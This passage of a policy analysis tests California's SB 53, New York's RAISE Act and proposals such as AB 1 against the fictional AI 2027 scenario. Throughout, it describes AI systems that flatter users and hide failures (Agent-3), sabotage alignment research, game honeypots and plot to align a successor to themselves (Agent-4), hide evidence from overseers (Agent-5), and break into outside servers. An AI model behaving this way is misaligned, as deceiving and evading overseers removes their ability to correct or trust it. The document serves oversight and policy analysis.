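| Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and write a memo (September) | Possibly an incident report; probably a summary | Probably both | The DFS office by 18 September; OES by 30 September | No |
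| A newspaper publishes the leaked memo (October) | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | Yes, through the leak |
| A committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4 (October) | Nothing until the next summary | Same | OES and the DFS office by 31 December | No |

The summaries work best for Agent-2. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if the model escaped, it could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The laws list evading a developer's control as dangerous conduct, so an honest summary would have to mention the finding. But the summary would arrive 75 days after the discovery. By then, Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2 and OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-3. The spies and a few dozen federal officials have known about Agent-2 since January.

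OpenBrain could omit from its summary that Agent-2 had tripled the company's pace of algorithmic progress, since neither law treats the automation of research as a catastrophic risk. The same omission would matter more on 30 June, when the company is making about a year's algorithmic progress every month and most of its human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

AI 2027 also describes a gap over internal deployment similar to the one in the laws. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release, much as both laws do. As a result, officials in London still know nothing about Agent-3 in May 2027.

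The theft triggers neither law because nobody is hurt. The AI Futures Project imagines about 25 servers each leaking 4% of the model in an operation that takes less than two hours. One of OpenBrain's monitoring agents notices an anomalous transfer, and the company tells the White House. Real companies may not notice so quickly. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own tests. A developer unaware of a theft would not report it, even under a law that covered every theft of weights.

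### Whether Agent-4's conduct is a reportable incident

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which do most of the company's research and handle its cybersecurity. Agent-4 holds back on the alignment research most likely to expose it. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

Readers of the scenario know all this, but OpenBrain's researchers have only indirect evidence. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of the model's internals also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The researchers circulate a memo arguing that there is cause for concern.

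The only category of incident that might apply is deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring.

The exclusion for tests designed to elicit such deception should not help OpenBrain. The noise experiment is a kind of test, but it points to sabotage in Agent-4's ordinary work, and the probes also run during that work. OpenBrain also uses "honeypots", staged opportunities to misbehave. Agent-4 recognises these and behaves well, so the exclusion would mostly remove results that make Agent-4 look safe.

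OpenBrain has a better argument about the words "controls or monitoring", because sabotaging research on how to align the next model does not obviously subvert a control on the current one. A critic could reply that some of that research was a form of monitoring because it would have exposed Agent-4's scheming. But in September, nobody at the company can show which research would have done so.

Showing a materially increased catastrophic risk is much easier here than in the Hugging Face case, where that requirement was a serious obstacle. If a model is deceiving the company while guarding its network and designing its own successor, the risk of losing control of it has clearly grown, and the harm could easily exceed the legal threshold.

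The hardest question is whether the evidence is strong enough to require a report. The probes produce false positives, and OpenBrain's leaders consider the case circumstantial. New York's "reasonable belief" test requires less than proof, so OpenBrain would probably have to report by 18 September. California's deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident, and OpenBrain could say it suspected one but had not discovered one. This difference in wording could matter more than the 12 days between the deadlines, because it could determine whether California receives an incident report at all.

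The duty to report becomes clear in only one of the two endings. In the slowdown ending, investigators question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. They find that Agent-4 had been hiding its discoveries to align its successor to itself, which would be reportable in both states. In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-5 then makes sure that the Oversight Committee, the group of company and government representatives that now manages the project, never sees evidence that might lead it to stop. Because the duty becomes clear only if the company investigates properly, a company that fears what it would find has a reason not to investigate properly.

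The states could more dependably learn of the memo through the quarterly summary. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a transparency report must summarise assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's framework. The provision on internal use instead covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, and New York's wording is the same. A memo by the company's alignment researchers about the danger of a model in daily use seems to qualify, even if no formal procedure called for it. OpenBrain would then owe both states a summary by 30 September, about two weeks before the leak. The summary could say only that some staff had raised concerns and that management considered the evidence inconclusive.

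The public would not see either filing, and neither law lets the agencies that receive the filings make OpenBrain stop using Agent-4. The states' next annual reports would be due from January 2028 and could mention a September incident only in anonymous form. In the race ending, the AI Futures Project says December 2027 was probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

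### Agent-3-mini and the allies' access to Agent-3

OpenBrain announces in July that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper. Outside evaluators get the model only a week before release. One of them trains it further on public biological data and finds it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a bioweapon.

The transparency report would have to summarise this result if the test was part of an assessment under OpenBrain's framework, although the company could redact details for public safety. OpenBrain could truthfully add that the model is very hard to jailbreak on its own servers, so terrorists would need the weights to get much help from it. Neither law expressly requires the report to mention that China had stolen Agent-2's weights five months earlier, but OpenBrain might break the ban on misleading statements if it omitted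 the theft while relying on the security of the weights.

The report is due only if Agent-3-mini is legally a frontier model. The scenario does not give the computing power used to train it. If OpenBrain made it by modifying Agent-3, the total includes Agent-3's training, because the count covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model". If OpenBrain trained a new, smaller model to imitate Agent-3, it could argue that only the new model's training counts. Either way, Agent-3-mini would probably exceed 10^26 operations, since Agent-0, a much weaker model, took ten times that to train.

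But this margin would not last at the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project illustrates faster research by supposing that, with human researchers alone, the computing needed to train a model of a given quality halves every year. OpenBrain's algorithmic research is ten times faster by June 2027, so the computing needed would halve about every 36.5 days. A tenfold fall takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings, so after about four months OpenBrain could train a model as good as Agent-0 without reaching the threshold. The AI Futures Project expects diminishing returns to end this rapid decline eventually, but California reviews the definition only once a year.

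In August, the White House gives the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) limited access to some isolated copies of Agent-3. Until then, OpenBrain has used the full model only internally. A foreign government is a third party in the ordinary sense, so giving them access probably counts as deployment under both laws. The exception for evaluation probably does not apply, since the White House's purpose is to build goodwill for a possible conflict.

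OpenBrain could argue that the White House, not the developer, made the model available. If that argument failed, the company would have to publish a report on Agent-3 but could redact most of it on national security grounds. Readers could already guess from the name "Agent-3-mini" that an Agent-3 existed. The report might also give them a redacted summary of Agent-3's risks, two months before the newspaper story about Agent-4.

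### OpenBrain's assurances

In August, OpenBrain tells the president that its systems have been extensively tested and are fully obedient. Neither law limits its ban on misleading statements to public ones, so both bans seem to cover a private briefing. In April, the company's researchers had disagreed about what Agent-3 was trying to do, and their attempts to verify its alignment had been inconclusive. "Fully obedient" would be hard to defend as a reasonable summary of that evidence, even if the person who said it was sincere. But a state attorney general would probably not hear about the briefing.

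The race ending contains a harder case. After the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain says officially that it is adding safety measures to make its AI more capable and more trustworthy. The AI Futures Project writes that company leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" that these measures have worked. The exception for honest mistakes requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, and the leaders' belief is harder to call reasonable once the memo has been in the newspaper. An attorney general would have a decent case, but would probably need many months to bring it to judgment, and Agent-5 is running inside the company by November.

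### How a federal contract changes the answers

Both laws become less useful as OpenBrain works more closely with the federal government. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, according to a clause near the end of AGORA's copy of the act. OpenBrain has such a contract with the Department of Defense, and the government adds security requirements to it in February 2027. If the new terms allowed only people with federal clearance to receive information about Agent-2, OpenBrain could refuse to send its March summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has no such clause, so OpenBrain would still have to send New York a summary unless federal secrecy law overrode that requirement.

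The contract also affects employees, who from May need a security clearance to work on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or dismisses some people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information. Someone dismissed in advance has not disclosed anything, and the company can cite the lack of a clearance as a separate reason for the dismissal. The person who later leaks the memo to the *New York Times* would not be protected, though a covered employee could have sent it to California's attorney general.

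In October the government expands the contract again to create the Oversight Committee. Both laws' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". OpenBrain could therefore claim that its internal use of Agent-4 had become a federal activity, whose risks it no longer had to assess or report. This argument seems weak, since OpenBrain still runs the model and its own leaders sit on the committee. It would be stronger if the government took over the project completely.

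### The same events with the authors' package in force

Suppose instead that a law containing all seven of the authors' near-term requests took effect on 1 January 2027 and OpenBrain obeyed it.

The largest change would come in January, when OpenBrain would have to announce that Agent-2 had tripled its research speed and could probably survive on its own if it escaped. The public would know this nine months before the leak. The timing could matter politically, because in the scenario OpenBrain's American rivals do not push for rules to slow it down until July, and by then OpenBrain has enough support from the president to block them. Legislators who heard in January would have a better chance of passing such rules.

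The theft would probably still happen. OpenBrain's security in early 2027 is at RAND's SL3, which is not meant to stop a determined state. Under the package, the company would tell the government this in January, and officials might impose their security requirements a few weeks sooner. But Chinese intelligence has been inside the company for years, so that might not be enough to prevent the theft.

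At least ten thousand outside researchers would also have access to each model OpenBrain used internally. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 suggests that outsiders could help a great deal. In it, OpenBrain brings in several dozen top alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise, and they help expose Agent-4. But these researchers work inside the project, where they can question frozen copies of the model that cannot communicate with one another and compare the answers using a specially trained lie detector. The monitored access that Kokotajlo proposed in the AI Futures Project's 2025 essay would let outsiders test the model's behaviour but would not give them all of this access.

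Researchers would have a better chance with Agent-3, which flatters its users, covers up its failures and makes weak experimental results look exciting. Ten thousand researchers would probably document much of this behavior by the summer. That would be valuable because OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4.

In September, OpenBrain's public safety case would have to address the evidence in the memo, and its employees could criticise the case openly. The public would learn of the evidence about a month earlier than it does through the leak. OpenBrain is making a year's algorithmic progress each week, so that month would bring about four years of progress at the old speed, although AI 2027 expects Agent-4's design to reach its limits soon.

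Earlier disclosure still might not change the ending. The leak and the public backlash happen before the story splits, so both endings include them. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so only two people vote differently. The AI Futures Project attributes the vote to slow down partly to "immense public pressure", but the committee in the race ending votes to continue despite similar pressure. Nine more months of pressure might change two votes, but it might also give OpenBrain and the White House time to get used to it.

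In its June 2025 list, the AI Futures Project also asked companies not to develop or deploy better AIs when their safety cases were too weak, and this request would matter more. With the memo in circulation, OpenBrain could not convincingly argue that Agent-4 was aligned. It would have to argue that Agent-4 could do no serious harm even if misaligned, while relying on Agent-4 for cybersecurity. If the request were an enforced rule, OpenBrain could not have built Agent-5. But such a rule would limit what a company may do, which disclosure alone would not achieve.

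A safety case can also cover the wrong risk. In the race ending, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028 after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. That is true, but the danger comes from Agent-5's own goals, which the safety case doesn't address. The version the AI 2027 authors ask for would require the company to address those goals, but by 2028 the humans checking the argument would depend on Agent-5 to explain it.

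Publishing the model specification would also help guard against insiders using the AIs to take over the world, which some executives and officials fantasise about in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain's specification is vague about whom the AIs obey, but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. The Oversight Committee fixes this only in November, by requiring all its members to approve changes to the specification and letting them read one another's conversations with the models. If the specification had been public since January, outsiders would have had ten months before then to demand a clearer and safer chain of command.

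Disclosure would also have drawbacks. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind and would learn in January how much Agent-2 was helping. The Chinese company DeepCent would learn little, because its government's spies already know. But AI 2027 assumes this spying, so the scenario doesn't show that disclosure is harmless. If OpenBrain had been secure, Beijing would have learned something new from the January announcement.

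Disclosure would help DeepCent more under the position Kokotajlo took in July 2026, when he told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Under that rule, OpenBrain would have published the algorithmic advances behind Agent-3, and DeepCent could have used them without spying. But the authors propose this level of transparency as part of a deal in which the United States and China both slow down, and AI 2027 has no such deal.

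### What could make the results different

AI 2027 is fiction and is not evidence that events will unfold as it describes. The AI Futures Project calls predicting superhuman AI impossible and thinks progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

The laws would work very differently if AI progress were five times slower or faster than in AI 2027. At the slower speed, the nine months between Agent-2 and the leak would last almost four years. OpenBrain would send OES and the DFS office about 15 summaries in that time, and both legislatures could amend their laws after seeing what was missing. At the faster speed, the same events would take less than two months and could all fall between one quarterly filing and the next.

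The real industry also looks different from the one in the story. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies now seem to be competing for the lead, and describes a scenario in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. Close competition might lead companies to release their models sooner, which would trigger more transparency reports. Competition would also make it harder for any one company to stop using a model like Agent-4.

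OpenBrain might deliberately break the law. New York's maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation is about 45 minutes of the company's 2026 revenue. Its leaders believe they are in a race for control of the most powerful technology in history, and the president supports them. They might also break the law without meaning to, by deciding that the signs of sabotage were false alarms and that they had nothing to report.

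Finally, the federal government might overturn the laws. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that a recent White House order sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and broadband funding cuts. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one and a federal court can strike one down. In the scenario, the White House is OpenBrain's partner by early 2027 and wants to keep the company's models secret, so it would have an obvious motive to seek either outcome.

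## Amending the laws to meet the demands

California could meet most of the seven requests by amending SB 53, and a bill introduced in December 2026, AB 1, would make some of the needed changes. The bill would give state officials much more information, much sooner, about what happens inside AI companies. It would do less to inform the public, and so would the three main bills in Congress.

### What AB 1 would change

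Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53, co-sponsor the bill. The table compares SB 53 with her office's summary of AB 1.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable incidents | Mostly those that have hurt someone | Also loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
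| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | One hour |
| Risk assessment | Whatever the company's framework promises | Compulsory before internal use and before release |
| Outside checking | None required | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | OES can issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it |
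| Test for a large developer | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

The compulsory assessment before internal use is probably the most important change. Under SB 53 a company can report less by testing less, but under AB 1 it would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a new model internally. It might still not have to assess how much the model speeds up AI research, unless the bill also widens the definition of catastrophic risk.

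State-assigned evaluators would solve a problem METR and Redwood Research faced in August, when OpenAI decided which week of records they could study. An evaluator working at the company all year could have asked about the agents' messages in May. The company also wouldn't choose its own evaluators, although their value would still depend on what they could see and whom they could tell.

Emergency orders would give OES its first power to make a company act. In AI 2027, OES could have ordered OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 for network security once it received the researchers' memo, if OES accepted the memo as evidence of an incident. OES would have had to act on circumstantial evidence, against a company the president supported.

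The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that have no revenue yet. But companies would argue about which research counts as "frontier". If the test replaces the revenue threshold, a very large company that trained a frontier model cheaply might also avoid the strictest rules.

AB 1 has better political prospects than it would have had a year earlier. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, ordered new safety rules in September that revived parts of it, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November he published wide-ranging recommendations on AI risk, and LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the most striking one. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a more drastic package, introduced on the same day as AB 1, that includes a temporary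 moratorium on self-improving AI. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign these bills.

If AB 1 follows SB 53's timetable, the governor will sign it in the autumn of 2027 and it will take effect on 1 January 2028, about ten months before Kokotajlo's median forecast for expert-level AI.

### What AB 1 leaves out

The summary from Bauer-Kahan's office doesn't mention model specifications or public disclosure of internal capabilities. It includes a duty to carry out the new risk assessments but doesn't mention publishing the results, and the faster incident reports go to the government. It also doesn't mention stolen weights, so a theft that hasn't hurt anyone might still go unreported.

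In the earlier example, testers find on 1 February that a new model can break into well-defended corporate networks. With AB 1 in force, the company would have to assess the model before using it internally, and an on-site evaluator would probably learn the result within days. The public could still have to wait until the model's release on 1 August to learn it.

A short addition to the bill could change that. An invented clause might read:

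> A large frontier developer shall publish a notice within 15 days of finding that an unreleased model has reached a capability threshold in the developer's framework. The notice shall name the threshold and the date. Every framework shall include a threshold for speeding up AI research.

The notice resembles the report to the attorney general that Senator Wiener agreed to in July 2025, but it would go to everyone. The final SB 53 does not require that report. In the example, the public would know by 16 February. As in the compromise Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024, the company would not have to reveal how it built the model. The second sentence would stop a company from leaving AI research off its list of thresholds.

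If SB 53 were amended only to require the public notice, companies would be tempted to set vague thresholds or stop testing for them. AB 1 would make both harder, because it would make the assessment compulsory and a state-assigned evaluator could dispute a company's interpretation of its own threshold. The public notice would therefore work better as part of AB 1.

The legislature could add a duty to publish model specifications at the same time.

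### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI's request.

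OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

SB 53's incident rules already cover unreleased models, so the request is partly wrong about the gap. OpenAI's definition would still help because it depends on confidential information, not on injuries or catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet that definition.

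But the definition requires a third party. It would not cover a model that edited its own developer's monitoring logs, or Agent-4's sabotage of research inside OpenBrain. These are closer to the events AI 2027 warns about most. AB 1's wording on loss of control could cover them, depending on how the bill defines the term.

Some observers suspected OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, said the new duties could become a "moat" protecting established companies. Smaller developers would need more staff, monitoring technology and review committees. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier, when it wrote to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

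Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, which is compatible with suspecting that they would create a moat. How much of a moat depends on who has to follow the rules. If only large frontier developers had to monitor their training runs, a small competitor would gain an advantage until it grew, but the suspicion would be much stronger if every frontier developer had to. AB 1 falls between the two because its spending test would give well-funded start-ups the heaviest duties before they had earned much.

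Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has criticised OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, welcomed OpenAI's specific request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to have OpenAI say so. OpenAI published the request with only days left in California's legislative session, and in December SB 53 still lacked the requested change.

### What New York's office could do by rule

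The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) doesn't have to wait for another law. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, its power to add reporting and publication requirements could plausibly support rules that make large developers:

- include internal models' test scores, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research, in their quarterly summaries;
- file an extra summary within a few days when a model first reaches one of the company's capability thresholds;
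- publish the specification for each model they release;
- file outside evaluators' reports, with the conditions the company placed on them;
- tell the office which attackers their defences should stop, and when someone last tested those defences;
- report any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

This would cover much of the checklist, though most of the disclosure would go to officials. Rules that require filings are also safer in court than an order to publish the confidential summaries. Companies could still challenge the rule on stolen weights because the 2026 rewrite narrowed that category, but the office could answer that the rule adds a separate report without changing the definition. A rule about specifications would be easier to defend, since the statute does not make them confidential.

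The office could not use this power to protect employees or stop a company from using a model, and it probably could not order an audit with it either. A company might also avoid the rules by keeping an internal model outside New York.

Rulemaking normally takes months because an agency has to publish a draft and consider comments, but it is still faster than passing a bill and waiting for it to take effect. The department is part of the governor's administration, so the office's willingness to make rules may matter as much as the legal limits on its power to do so.

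### The federal order and the bills in Congress

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states have continued to advance and enact AI legislation despite President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws and the legislative recommendations the White House released in March 2026. Hochul signed the rewritten RAISE Act that same month. Illinois enacted its own law later in the year, and SB 53 remained in force.

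Congress is the larger threat to the two laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It covered laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and that phrase describes much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, the bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

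A Senate draft in September proposed a different exchange, overriding state AI laws but letting the government block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft moved quickly. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

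By December the leading federal proposals no longer included a provision to override state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these proposals, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference from the other two |
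|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators based inside the companies | The government can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of research |

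The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the AI 2027 authors want, and in some respects it goes further. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, so a company could no longer use a model for months before any outsider examines it. The bill would also include safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

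The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times in those 18 months, and the best models would be completing tasks 32 times as long. If Congress passed the bill at the end of March 2027, most of it would take effect at the end of September 2028, barely a month before Kokotajlo's median.

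The override could also come back. Obernolte has not formally backed the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking, and the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Sponsors who need more Republican votes might have to offer companies relief from state laws. All three bills will also have to start again in January, when a new Congress meets.

External safety audits may begin before any of these amendments pass. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A later administration could drop that demand without Congress's approval.

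### The seven requests

Pending proposals come closest to meeting the requests that involve officials and evaluators. There is no obvious sponsor for requiring developers to tell the public about internal capabilities or to publish specifications.

| Request | Change the law would need | Closest proposal | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal capabilities | A public version of the confidential summaries that covers research speed-up | AB 1 and the SAFE AI Act, for officials only | Rivals learn what is achievable |
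| Speed of disclosure | A public notice when a model first reaches a threshold | None | Companies set vaguer thresholds |
| Model specification | Publication of specifications and system prompts, including for internal models | None | Companies write vaguer rules |
| Safety cases | A published argument for each important model | AB 1's risk assessments, with no stated duty to publish | Nobody agrees on what makes such an argument sound |
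| Employee warnings | Protection for all staff and contractors, and for reports to independent safety organisations | AB 1 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proprietary information leaks |
| Outside checking | A right of access for evaluators the company does not choose | AB 1 and the SAFE AI Act | Evaluators see secrets, and there are few of them |
| Weight security | A confidential filing on the level of protection, and a report of every theft | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, for thefts | The filings would interest thieves |

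The employee provisions are hard to compare because Bauer-Kahan's office promises stronger protections without describing them. Extending the protections to contractors would matter more under AB 1, since the bill would bring more outsiders into the companies.

California's new auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, don't meet the request for outside checking, because they give nobody access to a developer.

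### The case against broader duties

OpenAI said that strengthening its testing and training environments had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". To meet a one-hour deadline, a company would need someone on duty at all times who can recognise a danger to life and has the authority to report it. In a crisis, writing to the state may take the engineers who understand the problem away from fixing it. These duties could deter a company with a few dozen researchers from trying to compete at the frontier, which would leave customers dependent on even fewer companies.

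This is a good reason to keep the duties of small developers light, but a weaker one for sparing companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost such a company less than 3% of that budget. Monitoring training runs would cost much more, but a company would need to do most of it anyway to know whether its models were escaping.

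Critics of state regulation also warn of a patchwork of state laws. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly build a different one for each state, so the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. States might also impose conflicting duties. One could require a company to publish a finding that another required it to keep confidential. AB 1 would make this problem somewhat worse, because California would abandon the definition of a critical safety incident that it now shares with New York and Illinois.

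OpenAI's answer is "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules until Congress turns them into a national standard. Calvin replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism". States can more easily make disclosure rules compatible than safety standards. A company can use the same specification for every state, and it can meet a 72-hour deadline by sending New York the report it has already sent California within 24 hours. But separate state licences or required safeguards could be incompatible. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger against state versions of the MONITOR Act than against most of the seven requests.

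Trade secrets are a bigger problem for embedded evaluators than for anything in the current laws, because someone who works inside a company all year will learn which experiments succeeded. If evaluators send detailed findings to OES, the agency will become a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services than any single company. The state could reduce that danger by having evaluators send OES only their conclusions. Specifications and whistleblower protection require far less secrecy, so this objection is little reason to delay them.

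The strongest objection to AB 1 is that it could produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. A company that can be penalized for failing to report, but not for reporting too much, will report anything doubtful, and a 24-hour deadline makes it report when it knows least about what happened. OpenAI's own staff missed the significance of what they saw in May 2026, and an official who received a short account of it among hundreds of others would probably have missed it too.

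Ziosi and co-authors say that how incident reports are sorted is one of the design choices that will shape California's approach for years. One co-author, Michael Chen, has since joined OES, so the agency has at least some specialist help. A sensible rule would apply the 24-hour deadline only when a model reaches an outside system without permission or deceives its developer, and let companies list lesser events every quarter. AB 1's evaluators could also tell OES which reports deserve attention, since they would know what is normal at each company.

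Legislators also have a reason to wait. As the same Carnegie report explains, AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench an ineffective policy, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and OES has not yet published its first annual summary of incidents. Legislators who wait for a few of those summaries would know much more about which duties are useful. But on OES's reading of the law, the summaries could leave out events like last summer's intrusions. Several more years of reports under the present definition might show very little, and on Kokotajlo's forecast there may be time for only one or two. Having the new duties expire after, say, three years would limit the damage if they were badly designed.
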